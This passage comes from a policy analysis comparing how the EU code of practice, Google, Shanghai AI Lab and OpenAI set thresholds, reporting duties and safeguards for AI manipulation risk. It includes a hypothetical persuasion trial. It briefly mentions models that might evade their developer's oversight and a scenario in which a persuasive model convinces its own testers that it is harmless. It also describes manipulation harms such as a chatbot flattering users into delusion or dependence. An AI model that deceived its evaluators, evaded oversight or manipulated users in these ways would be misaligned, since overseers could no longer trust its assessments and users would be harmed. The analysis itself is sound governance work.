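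Commitment 6 also requires developers to protect the model against theft, unless it is less capable than a model that anyone can already download.

### The Model Report and the shortcut for similar models

The developer explains its decision in a Model Report, which it should normally send to the AI Office by the day of release. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead.

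For manipulation, the report must contain the risk estimate, the results of every relevant evaluation, and how the testers ran and scored them. It must compare the risk with and without safeguards and, where applicable, the model's scores with those of humans. The developer must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each evaluation. These samples could be especially useful for manipulation, because an official with no technical training can read a conversation and form a view on whether it is manipulative.

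The developer must also state what would invalidate its reasoning. A company might write that it considers the risk acceptable as long as the model can't remember users between conversations. If it later adds memory, it must reassess the model and update the report before releasing the change. Even without such a change, a company's most capable models generally need an updated report every six months. Companies have to publish only a summary of the report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

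A developer can avoid part of this work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The developer compares the two models separately for each risk, so a new model could qualify for manipulation and still need a full cyber assessment. A model qualifies if the developer foresees no materially different scenario, the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks (apart from trivial differences), and there is no other reason to think the risk has materially increased. The developer then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk, before or after release.

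The weak point is the choice of reference model. Any model on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025 can be the reference, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. That could include a model nobody has tested for manipulation. The benchmark condition is also easier to satisfy where good benchmarks are scarce. A new model might look no more manipulative than its predecessor because the available tests are too imprecise to show a difference, although the code requires a wider margin to allow for measurement error.

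### Which manipulation harms count as serious incidents

Commitment 9 requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The company must report if it has established that its model led to the harm, directly or indirectly, or if it suspects so "with reasonable likelihood". None of the deadlines mentions manipulation, but manipulation could cause each kind of harm:

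| What the model led to | First report due within | A manipulation case that could qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | A model impersonates an engineer and persuades an operator to disable a power station |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Personalised messages trick an employee into revealing a password |
| A death | 10 days | A companion chatbot encourages a vulnerable user to take their own life |
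| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Months of flattery deepen a user's delusions until they need hospital care |

Cases with an identifiable victim are the clearest. The fourth category expressly includes mental health, so a developer would have to report severe psychological harm even if it had decided that flattery was not "strategic distortion". It is less certain that a developer would have to report fraud. Losing one's life savings is surely serious, but the code does not specify whether money counts as property or how large a loss has to be.

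An influence operation that swung an election might not count as a reportable incident. It would injure nobody and damage no property, so the developer would have to ask whether anyone had breached an EU obligation that protects fundamental rights. If the operators had profiled voters illegally, they would have broken data protection law, and the incident might be reportable. It might also be reportable if they had breached Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans some manipulative practices. But covert persuasion by people who broke neither rule could change a government without triggering a reporting deadline. A gradual loss of public trust would be even harder to report, since it has no victim, no date and no single model behind it.

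Covert influence is also hard to notice. A stolen database or a failed power station leads to an investigation, but people whose opinions have changed seldom ask whether a language model was responsible. If a developer discovers an operation and shuts it down early, the episode may count only as a "near miss", which doesn't by itself require an incident report. But the developer must update the Model Report if the episode undermines its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable.

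The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report includes an analysis of the causes and of the outputs that contributed. Those outputs might be a single piece of code in a cyberattack, or thousands of individually unalarming messages to a user who became delusional over a year.

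### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has sold Model A since March 2025 and wants to release a stronger model, Model B. The figures below are invented.

The developer first checks whether it can avoid a full assessment of Model B by using Model A as a reference. Model A is old enough, but Model B scores higher on a persuasion benchmark and can remember earlier conversations, so the developer needs the full assessment. It writes three scenarios: a covert referendum campaign, an investment scam, and a chatbot that makes its users dependent. To inform them, it reads studies of past influence operations and interviews heavy users of companion apps.

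The developer next needs a risk tier for manipulation. METR's November 2025 template has none, so the developer turns to the earlier version. Its tier covers a model that can "manipulate individuals or groups at scale" into harmful actions they would not otherwise take. The techniques include exploiting cognitive vulnerabilities, creating very persuasive false beliefs and running deeply personalised campaigns. METR left the justification and the scenarios blank.

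The developer has to turn this definition into something it can measure. The phrase "would not otherwise take" requires a control group. To keep the trial ethical, the developer interprets "harmful" as a small loss. Each volunteer receives a €10 bonus, and the model, instructed to lie, tries to talk them into a bad investment. The developer takes "at scale" to mean that the model works without human help and costs a few cents per conversation. It decides that a model reaches the tier if it raises the share of people who invest by 10 percentage points, about what professional salespeople achieved in an earlier trial.

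This tier can be measured, but it now concerns losing ten euros in a single conversation. It provides reasonable evidence about scams, weaker evidence about referendums, and hardly any about dependence. To cover dependence, the developer also measures how often Model B discourages people from ending a conversation.

For cyber offence, the developer could have copied METR's tier almost unchanged and counted how many hacking challenges the model solved, without needing volunteers or an ethics committee. The biological tier requires more judgement, but METR offers a practical test. A model counts as reaching the tier if it does about as well on biology benchmarks as models whose developers have already taken precautions. However, METR warns that benchmark scores don't translate clearly into real-world harm for any of the risks.

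The trial has 2,000 participants. In the control group, who chat with the model about something else, 20% make the investment. In the other group, Model B, with its safeguards removed, tries to persuade people to invest, and 27% do. The difference is 7 points, with a margin of error of about 4, so the true effect could plausibly be from 3 to 11 points. The best estimate is below the tier's threshold, but the top of the range is above it. Given the safety margin it must apply, the developer treats Model B as having reached the tier. A university team repeats the trial and gets a similar result.

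Risk modelling adds more uncertainty. If a campaign reached 500,000 voters and worked as well as the trial, it would change 35,000 votes. If people in real life were ten times harder to persuade, it would change 3,500. The developer has no good way to choose between these figures, and either could decide a close referendum. The developer records the risk as unlikely but high-impact. It would also have to guess about a cyberattack on a power grid, but it could at least roughly estimate the cost of the damage.

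The developer then adds two safeguards. It trains Model B to refuse to persuade people under a false identity, and it limits how many conversations one customer can automate. With these safeguards, the effect falls to 4 points even when testers try to break them, again with a margin of error of about 4. The top of that range is still below 10, so the developer judges the risk acceptable for a model that runs on its own servers. That judgment would not hold if the developer published the weights, because anyone could then remove the safeguards.

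The developer still has to define a tier that Model B has not reached, so it sets one at 20 points and estimates when a later model might get there. It puts the trial, its reasoning and at least five randomly chosen conversations into the Model Report. Three months after release, it finds through monitoring that 400 accounts are posting about a mayoral election, and it closes them. It has to file an incident report only if it finds that the campaign led to one of the listed harms. But it had called such a campaign unlikely, so it should probably revisit that estimate.

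### Enforcement powers and fines

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties, through the AI Office, since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes powers to demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any provider with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

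Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code, and for every level of access that the developer's own staff have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't see what the testers are doing. The Commission could therefore run its own manipulation tests on a version without safeguards. If it finds a likely breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

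The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. This may make it harder to appoint experts on manipulation if the few people who have tested models for it did so while working for these companies.

The Commission can use these powers to enforce the AI Act, not the code. If a signatory never defined a manipulation tier, the Commission could not fine it merely for ignoring Measure 4.1, and would have to show a breach of the Act, most obviously of Article 55. The missing tier would be useful evidence of a breach, particularly if other signatories had defined one.

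The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, mainly affects other parts of the Act. It postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems and bans systems that generate non-consensual intimate material. But it also extends the AI Office's role from models to some products. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the Office now has sole responsibility for supervising an AI system when the same provider developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. The National Law Review reports that the Office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

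This partly answers Microsoft's objection about testing the bare model. When a developer runs its own chatbot, a single regulator can now examine the model, the personality the company gave it and the features that keep people talking. A companion app that an unrelated company builds on the same model isn't covered, unless the app is part of a very large platform.

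## Voluntary capability thresholds for manipulation

A developer can define a dangerous level of manipulative ability and tie safeguards to it even if no law or code requires this. Google did so in September 2025, when version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added a "critical capability level", Google's term for a capability threshold, for harmful manipulation. Version 3.1 (2026) kept the definition word for word. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI have published a framework with warning lines and red lines, which any developer can adopt.

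Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, write that Google addresses risks in proportion to their severity and has sharpened its capability levels to identify the threats that need the strictest controls. The advantage of a high threshold for manipulation is that it leaves ordinary persuasive uses alone until a model becomes unusually dangerous. The drawback is that protection against manipulation then depends almost entirely on where the company sets the threshold and who decides whether a model has reached it.

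### What Google's level covers

A model reaches "harmful manipulation level 1" if, through its interactions with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and this would reasonably result in additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google doesn't define any of these terms in the version 3.1 glossary. A gang that uses a model to talk pensioners out of their savings is a useful example for working out what they might require.

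To work "systematically", the model would presumably have to succeed regularly and with many kinds of people, not just occasionally with the most trusting. "Substantially" concerns the size of the change. A pensioner who hands over their life savings has changed substantially, unlike one who only comes to think slightly better of an investment. The model must also change both beliefs and behaviour, whereas under the EU code either is enough. A model that shamed people into paying without convincing them of anything might therefore fall short of Google's level.

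A scam counts toward Google's manipulation threshold only if Google has identified its context as high-stakes. Personal finance, elections and health are obvious candidates, but the framework doesn't list the contexts. Google says it has developed specific scenarios for each type of risk, but the framework doesn't include them.

A footnote defines "additional" harm as harm beyond what would happen without generative AI, so fraud that would have happened anyway does not count. The EU code leaves this baseline open. "Expected" harm normally combines probability with size, so a 1% chance of ruining a million people would count the same as the certain ruin of 10,000. Google gives no figure for "severe".

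The level covers only misuse, which Google describes as "threat actors" using a model's capabilities to cause harm. It therefore excludes a chatbot that flatters its users into dependence without anyone directing it to. The phrase about interactions may narrow the level further, since Google DeepMind (2026) describes the level as concerning "direct human-AI interactions". That would include a fake account that argues with voters but perhaps not a thousand posts that voters merely read. A separate level, for "stealth and situational awareness", covers models that might evade their own developer's oversight.

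Google calls the manipulation level "exploratory" because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and it warns that the level may change substantially. The label doesn't exempt a model from the rest of the process. In version 3.0 of the framework, Google attached the same release conditions to the manipulation level as to the CBRN and cyber levels, but none to the exploratory levels for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also lists manipulation among four main risk domains and treats misalignment separately. Version 3.1 gave misalignment a firmer place in the framework, so manipulation is now the only risk labeled exploratory.

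Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that version 3.1 was still the newest on Google DeepMind's list in late September 2026.

### From the first warning to the release decision

Google assesses each new frontier model against its levels before first releasing it outside the company, though it can skip this for low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers. It mainly uses "early warning evaluations", which test for the threats in its scenarios. Google DeepMind briefly links its tests for manipulation to its studies with human participants in its 2026 post. Google fully reassesses a later version of a model only if the model's abilities have materially increased and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

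Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level to give itself time to react, since a model could otherwise reach the level before the next assessment. If a model crosses the alert threshold for manipulation, Google examines how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards. But if Google concludes that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may instead include changing the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the original threshold was badly placed, since constant alerts are no use. But it also means that a company under pressure to release a model could respond to an alert by making the threshold less sensitive.

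If the model reaches the level itself, Google develops safeguards and tests whether people can get around them. It lists the same options for all three misuse risks, including further safety training, monitoring, closing abusive accounts, verifying users and paying outsiders to find flaws. Monitoring accounts would probably work better against the pension gang than training the model to refuse, because each message might look like an ordinary sales pitch.

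Google then assesses the residual risk. It considers how well the safeguards work, how likely misuse is and how bad it would be, how widely it plans to release the model, what other public models can do, and how often similar misuse has happened. It must also write a safety case, which sets out its argument that the severe risk is now acceptable so that others can assess it. For the pension scam, Google might argue that monitoring catches most automated fraud within hours and that the few conversations that get through can't cause harm on a severe scale.

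Google's "appropriate governance function" reviews all this, and the release goes ahead only if it finds the residual risk acceptable. Google may revise the assessment if monitoring turns up new evidence. If a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with governments.

The residual risk review applies only to releases outside the company. Google can keep developing a model that has reached the manipulation level, and use it internally, without that review. Google reasons that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by its own staff. A model that reaches none of the levels needs no safety case, because Google treats its risk as acceptable by definition.

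### Allowances for other companies' models

When judging residual risk, Google reasons that releasing a model probably adds little danger if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It can accept weaker security for a model's weights than it recommends if the protection matches what other developers give similar models. It can also publish the weights of a model that has reached the level if it decides that the benefits outweigh the risks.

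The first allowance makes sense in the case of the pension gang. If a rival's unprotected model works just as well, the gang will use that one, and Google's safeguards will mainly inconvenience honest customers. But this holds only if the models are substitutes, and Google's might be cheaper, speak more languages or have a more convincing voice. The allowance also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else.

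The allowance also fits poorly with the definition of the level. Google assesses a model's danger relative to a world without generative AI, but when deciding whether to release the model, it can compare it with AI that is already available. A model could therefore reach the manipulation level and still be released with light safeguards because competitors had already released similarly capable models.

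Google says that its recommended security levels will have limited social value unless the whole field applies them. For manipulation, the field is far from doing so, since few of the frameworks METR compared cover it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) does report an assessment of harmful manipulation, alongside CBRN and cyber, under xAI's own framework.

### Why CBRN, cyber and manipulation get the same security level

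Version 3.1 raised the recommended security for all three misuse risks from level 2 to "level 2+". The number comes from a scale that RAND, an American research organisation, developed for protecting model weights. The plus adds measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response to guard against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. Google recommends levels 3 and 4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research.

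| | CBRN | Cyber | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model must do | Help actors with low to medium resources cause additional severe harm | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional severe harm | Change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts enough to cause additional severe harm |
| Reason for strong security | Defences against some threats are hard to build | States might want the model | None stated |
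| Reason against stronger security | The actors it would help most are unlikely to be capable thieves | Automated defences and social adaptation | Slower harm and social defences |
| Lower "tracked" level | Yes | No | No |
| Exploratory | No | No | Yes |

For manipulation, Google gives only reasons against costly security, namely that the harm comes more slowly and that society can defend itself. It left this explanation essentially unchanged when it raised its security recommendation to 2+. In the change log, Google attributes the increase for all three risks to non-state actors and insiders, and gives no reason specific to manipulation.

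Google doesn't name the social defences it has in mind, but they presumably include journalists, fact-checkers, banks that query unusual payments, and people's own scepticism. These work best against claims that many people can see. The manipulation level concerns influence during interactions with a model. Those interactions may be private, so a fact-checker might never learn what the model told a user. Slow harm leaves more time to respond, but only if somebody notices it.

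The tracked levels Google introduced in version 3.1, which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm, create a bigger practical difference. If a model could help with a limited chemical attack, it would reach the CBRN tracked level, and Google would have to apply safeguards and assess the residual risk before release, but wouldn't need a safety case. A model that could help gangs defraud a few thousand pensioners might also cause significant harm, but no level in the framework would cover it. Google's other policies could still deal with the fraud. Google says it may add tracked levels for more risks as its analysis develops. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes a tracked-level assessment for CBRN but none for cyber or manipulation.

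### The Shanghai framework's yellow and red lines

Google's framework governs Google's own models. The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025, is a non-binding guideline for developers in general. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls it China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose models. Concordia AI also reports that 22 Chinese companies had signed separate safety commitments, but that these don't define which frontier risks the companies should prevent.

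The framework covers persuasion and manipulation together. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) is a companion report that applies the framework to 18 models. It describes the risk as models significantly shifting "human or model opinions" through dialogue, especially where the influence is opaque or unfair, often against the target's interests. The words "especially" and "often" make these typical features rather than conditions, so a chatbot that changed people's minds with accurate evidence could fit the description. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's website, gives a shorter description that omits unfairness.

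This is broader than Google's level in most respects. A model can meet it by changing opinions without changing behaviour, and the target can be another AI model, which could matter if one company's purchasing agent persuades another company's agent to accept a bad deal. The description also does not mention a high-stakes context or severe harm.

Red and yellow lines reflect severity. Red lines mark intolerable outcomes, and yellow lines mark threat scenarios that could lead to them. Developers are meant to consider where people will use the model, who or what poses the threat, and which capability makes the harm possible. For example, the same persuasive model would be more worrying on a dating site with many fraudsters than in a supervised classroom.

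The lines divide models into three zones:

- In the green zone, a developer can release the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, it must strengthen safeguards and control the model's deployment.
- In the red zone, it must suspend development, deployment or both until it has adequately reduced the risk.

The red line is potentially stricter than Google's level, since Google can continue developing a model that has reached that level. The yellow line resembles Google's alert threshold, but crossing the yellow line leads directly to stronger safeguards. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google may instead decide that the model is still far enough from danger and adjust the threshold.

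Shanghai AI Lab put most of the 18 models in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and none in the red. No model crossed the yellow line for cyber offence, but the lab could not rule out that most had crossed it for biological and chemical risks. It also found that newer models tended to have lower safety scores for persuasion and manipulation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the assessment in February 2026 and again included persuasion and manipulation.

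The 2025 result doesn't show that manipulation was the most urgent danger. The report counts a significant shift of opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation", so a fluent model can score badly without deceiving anyone. The required response is also hard to apply. Only five of the 18 models are proprietary and the rest are open-source, so some of those in the yellow zone must be models that people can already download, and nobody can control how people deploy those copies.

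### Vague terms, undisclosed contexts and revisions

Shanghai AI Lab can measure a shift of opinion, but its measure doesn't separate manipulation from a good argument. Google's level is aimed at serious harm, but two experts with the same test results could disagree about whether a model had reached it. Google says that the science is still developing and that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Its CBRN and cyber levels depend on the same undefined "severe scale", but an expert can at least describe a successful cyberattack, while a "substantial" change of belief needs further definition. As a signatory of the EU code, Google also needs a measurable tier for manipulation, but its published framework doesn't specify a test or score.

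Google's freedom to choose the contexts is a more serious weakness. If it left out elections, a model could be very good at swaying voters without reaching the level, and readers of the framework wouldn't know. Google says it draws on outside research and keeps looking for new risks. Its reports on individual models also help. The Gemini 4 Argon report has about 15 pages on manipulation, more than on cyber, with sections on threat models and independent external testing. This detail lets outsiders criticise Google's choices for a particular model, but it doesn't oblige Google to use the same contexts for the next one.

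Google also judges its own compliance. The framework mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, but doesn't name the body that makes the final decision or give outsiders a veto. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies against practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, because people may expect similar assurance from AI developers. An unnamed internal body applying an undefined threshold provides far less assurance than that. In August 2026, Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported that Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs, which led to fears for the team's independence. Outsiders would find it hard to tell if Google began judging models more leniently, though the move doesn't show that it will.

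Google can also rewrite the level at any time. It defends this by saying that the research is at an early stage. A company that could never correct a bad definition would be worse off. Google promises a review at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate or that the company isn't following it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an outside analysis, notes that version 3.1 was the first without a press release, though Google added a short passage to its September 2025 post.

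Version 3.1 of Google's framework is stricter than 3.0 in some ways and looser in others. Google strengthened the recommended security and removed the words "for example" from the introduction to its release conditions, which makes the conditions read more like requirements. But 3.0 called for a new assessment whenever a model's performance materially increased, while 3.1 adds the condition that the increase undermine the case for release. Google also replaced its promise to update the framework every year with a promise only to review it. For a model that crossed an alert threshold but remained far from the level, 3.0 suggested additional assessments, while 3.1 suggests changing the threshold. The change log records the stronger security but none of these looser provisions.

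## OpenAI's case for use rules and monitoring instead of pre-release thresholds

OpenAI set a capability threshold for persuasion 21 months before Google set one for manipulation, but dropped its threshold in April 2025. The company accepts that people use its models to manipulate others and regularly bans accounts for doing so. But it thinks rules on use, backed by monitoring, deal with the problem better than testing a model before release and holding it back if it scores too high.

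### The persuasion scale of 2023

The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, December 2023), tracked four risks: cybersecurity, CBRN, model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI graded each from low to critical. The persuasion grade depended on the strongest human persuasion a model could match. Strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of work, such as a long one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast. A model could produce anything up to its own level at almost no cost.

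| Level | How persuasive the model is | OpenAI's reason for the level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect | OpenAI may release the model |
| Medium | Like typical human content, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a random person | Similar to hiring a large, cheap, moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams | OpenAI may release the model |
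| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections | Tighter security, and no release until safeguards bring the risk down to medium |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest | A superhuman threat that could help someone control states or extract secrets | As for high, and no further development, except to improve safety, until safeguards bring the risk down to high |

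OpenAI planned to test each model with and without safeguards, including versions trained for misuse. A model that scored high on persuasion could not go on general release, even if it was harmless in the other three areas. OpenAI could still have released it with enough safeguards, such as limiting access to trusted users.

The scale measured persuasion rather than manipulation, so a model that used accurate facts to persuade a whole country to get vaccinated would have scored high. Only the critical level took people's interests into account. OpenAI also didn't define a "country-wide change agent", and such people would be hard to recruit as a comparison group for an experiment. OpenAI described the levels as speculative and expected to refine them.

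### Five criteria and the removal of persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify for tracking, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
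- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could cause the same outcome with the tools available in, for example, 2021, taking into account its scale, its cost and who is behind it.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

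OpenAI writes that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but does not say which criteria they fail. The same sentence refers to OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which suggests that severity was the main problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disagrees in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, where he concludes that the only technical ground he can find for the exclusion is the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable.

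Persuasion probably passes the "net new" test, because the test takes cost into account. Governments ran propaganda campaigns in 2021, but they could not hold a tailored conversation with every voter for a few cents each. A severe outcome is also plausible. During an epidemic, a campaign could talk enough people out of a vaccine that thousands died. But this depends on an epidemic. A distorted election might kill nobody, and economists would struggle to estimate its cost.

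Measurability is more doubtful, since an experiment that shows volunteers changing their minds may not closely track the potential for mass deaths. The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable is probably the hardest to meet, because most campaigns take weeks and other people can respond to them. Persuasion could therefore fail on severity, measurability or this last requirement, and failing any one is enough to exclude it.

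This explains why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, but not why it left persuasion off its new list of "research categories". That list covers capabilities that don't meet the criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm. It includes nuclear and radiological risks, which OpenAI says it cannot fully study without classified information, so being hard to measure evidently doesn't keep a risk off the list.

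Parts of the old persuasion category survived. In 2023 it included tests of deception and of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away information or access. The 2025 framework mentions deception under "undermining safeguards" and social engineering under "long-range autonomy". Both entries mainly concern what a model might do without human direction, and they don't cover a person who uses a model to persuade millions of people.

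OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) offers three measures in place of a threshold: the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave; restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse. OpenAI adds in the framework itself that it studies the emotional effects of its models and supports standards and state laws on content provenance, which help people trace where content came from.

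These measures are useful, but each is limited. Covert operators ignore terms of use, so a ban on manipulation mainly gives OpenAI grounds to close their accounts. Provenance data can help expose a fake photograph but does little to identify an AI-written comment pasted into a social network. None of these measures is a test of whether a model has become too persuasive to release.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The 2025 framework requires safeguards for a model at the critical level even during development. If Astra had instead been extraordinarily persuasive, the framework would not have required OpenAI to look for that ability or act on it.

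### The argument and its critics

OpenAI gives its reasons in a few sentences spread across its 2025 and 2026 frameworks. It argues, roughly, that a framework for catastrophes should cover only catastrophes, and that society can repair the damage from persuasion. Tests before release are, in its view, a poor way to deal with persuasion because much of the remedy lies with society and OpenAI can catch abusers once a model is in use.

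Keeping the framework narrow makes practical sense because good tests take time and skilled staff. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, objected in Fortune that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to children, people with low AI literacy and people in authoritarian states (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI can reply that its other safety work covers harms below the framework's bar. That is a fair answer for one child using a chatbot, but a weaker one for an authoritarian government using a model on its whole population.

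Mowshowitz accepts that present models are not very persuasive, and he had rated GPT-4 Turbo as low risk for persuasion on OpenAI's old scale. But he objects that OpenAI treats the risk as mundane and reversible, and he doesn't expect it to stay that way. OpenAI says it reviews its categories periodically, so it could restore persuasion as a category if the evidence changed. However, it is less likely to find that evidence if it no longer looks for it before each release. Miranda Bogen of CDT told Fortune it would be a "troubling trend" if companies gave risks lower priority just as models were getting closer to posing them.

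Mowshowitz agrees with OpenAI that if people can deal with a harm after it starts, that is a good reason for leaving it out of a safety framework. But he worries that a sufficiently persuasive model could talk people out of dealing with the harm, and could even convince its own testers that it was not persuasive. He expects this problem to start well below the old critical level.

The best reply to Mowshowitz's scenario is that a voter who talks to one chatbot also hears from relatives, journalists and the other side's chatbot, and a model would have to overcome all of them. This makes the scenario less likely, but it is a weak reason to drop the threshold. If models are nowhere near that level, OpenAI only has to run the tests to keep it.

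An AI safety researcher at another organisation, whom Fortune did not name, thought OpenAI's approach reasonable because manipulation is more amorphous than a biological attack or a cyberattack and hard to evaluate before release. A simple persuasion test would also count beneficial persuasion as a dangerous ability. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

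Mowshowitz answers that a risk does not go away because it needs more research, and that developers should make a qualitative judgement in the meantime. OpenAI could point out that it still studies persuasion, but it promises more for the research categories than for persuasion. For those categories, it commits to developing threat models and better tests, sharing summaries of its findings where feasible, and having its Safety Advisory Group consider whether the framework should change.

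OpenAI's point about society has some merit, since social networks and newspapers influence how far a message spreads. Mowshowitz agrees that society should handle some of the milder risks, but he does not think any social response could cope with a model that can convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

OpenAI's approach to biology also undercuts this part of its case. For critical biological capabilities, it promises both to support pandemic preparedness and to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It's unclear why the need for public measures should excuse the developer from similar obligations for persuasion when it doesn't for biology. Perhaps the developer has less influence over the outcome, because advertising agencies and propagandists already persuade people without AI and holding back one model would remove only a small part of the supply.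 That argument is reasonable for today's models, but it does not apply to a model that persuades far better than any human.

Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, told Fortune that the change looked like a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. He also wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue, which outsiders can't determine. OpenAI publishes some of what it finds through monitoring, so outsiders can partly judge whether the monitoring works.

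### The Frontier Governance Framework

Signing the EU code brought manipulation back into OpenAI's formal risk assessment. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers harmful manipulation and explains how the company meets the code and California's SB 53. The Preparedness Framework, which leaves harmful manipulation out, remains the basis for managing what OpenAI considers the most serious risks.

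OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines the risk as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. This definition is closer to the one in the EU code's second draft than to the code's current entry, which also covers distorted beliefs and the targeting of individual decision-makers.

The word "including" in OpenAI's definition leaves room for other cases. But someone writing risk scenarios from that definition would probably think of troll farms before thinking of a minister who receives false briefings or a lonely user who depends on a flattering chatbot.

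OpenAI sets three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. For example, a model reaches the second CBRN tier if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The section on manipulation has no tiers, although OpenAI writes there that "this risk tier" may change substantially. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory because the risk area is new.

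That is a weak reason for leaving the tiers out. OpenAI wrote tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of them exploratory, and they use terms such as "basic situational awareness" that are not obviously easier to measure than persuasion. Google also calls its manipulation level exploratory, but publishes a definition.

OpenAI mainly argues that many manipulation risks "are best addressed through system level mitigations", such as monitoring after release, rather than model evaluations beforehand. But developers use evaluations to estimate how dangerous a model might be, while monitoring helps limit what people do with it. OpenAI lists monitoring among its general safeguards, and it still evaluates models for cyber and biological risks before release.

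A better version of the argument is that the success of an influence operation may depend mostly on money, staff and access to an audience. If so, a model's persuasion score would predict little about the harm, and OpenAI would monitor every model the same way regardless of its score. Even then, a very high score could be a reason to monitor more closely, or to limit how many conversations one customer can automate.

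The EU code requires signatories to define measurable tiers for manipulation and estimate the probability and severity of harm, so they cannot rely on use rules and monitoring instead. OpenAI writes that it makes such estimates for the code's other three risks and is "in the early stages" of developing an approach to manipulation. It promises not to release a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it does not say what level is acceptable for manipulation.

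The document appears to fall short of the code, but it is only the public summary of OpenAI's EU framework. The full text, which the AI Office is entitled to see, could contain a manipulation tier. That seems unlikely, because OpenAI said publicly that it was still working out an approach, though it may have made progress since May. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once a year and to draw up a remediation plan if it finds that it isn't following the code.

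California's law gives OpenAI less reason to add a pre-release threshold for manipulation, since its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation. The new framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses from a single incident. That is a far lower bar than the Preparedness Framework sets, but a campaign that slowly changes public opinion is still hard to describe as a single incident.

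### What monitoring finds

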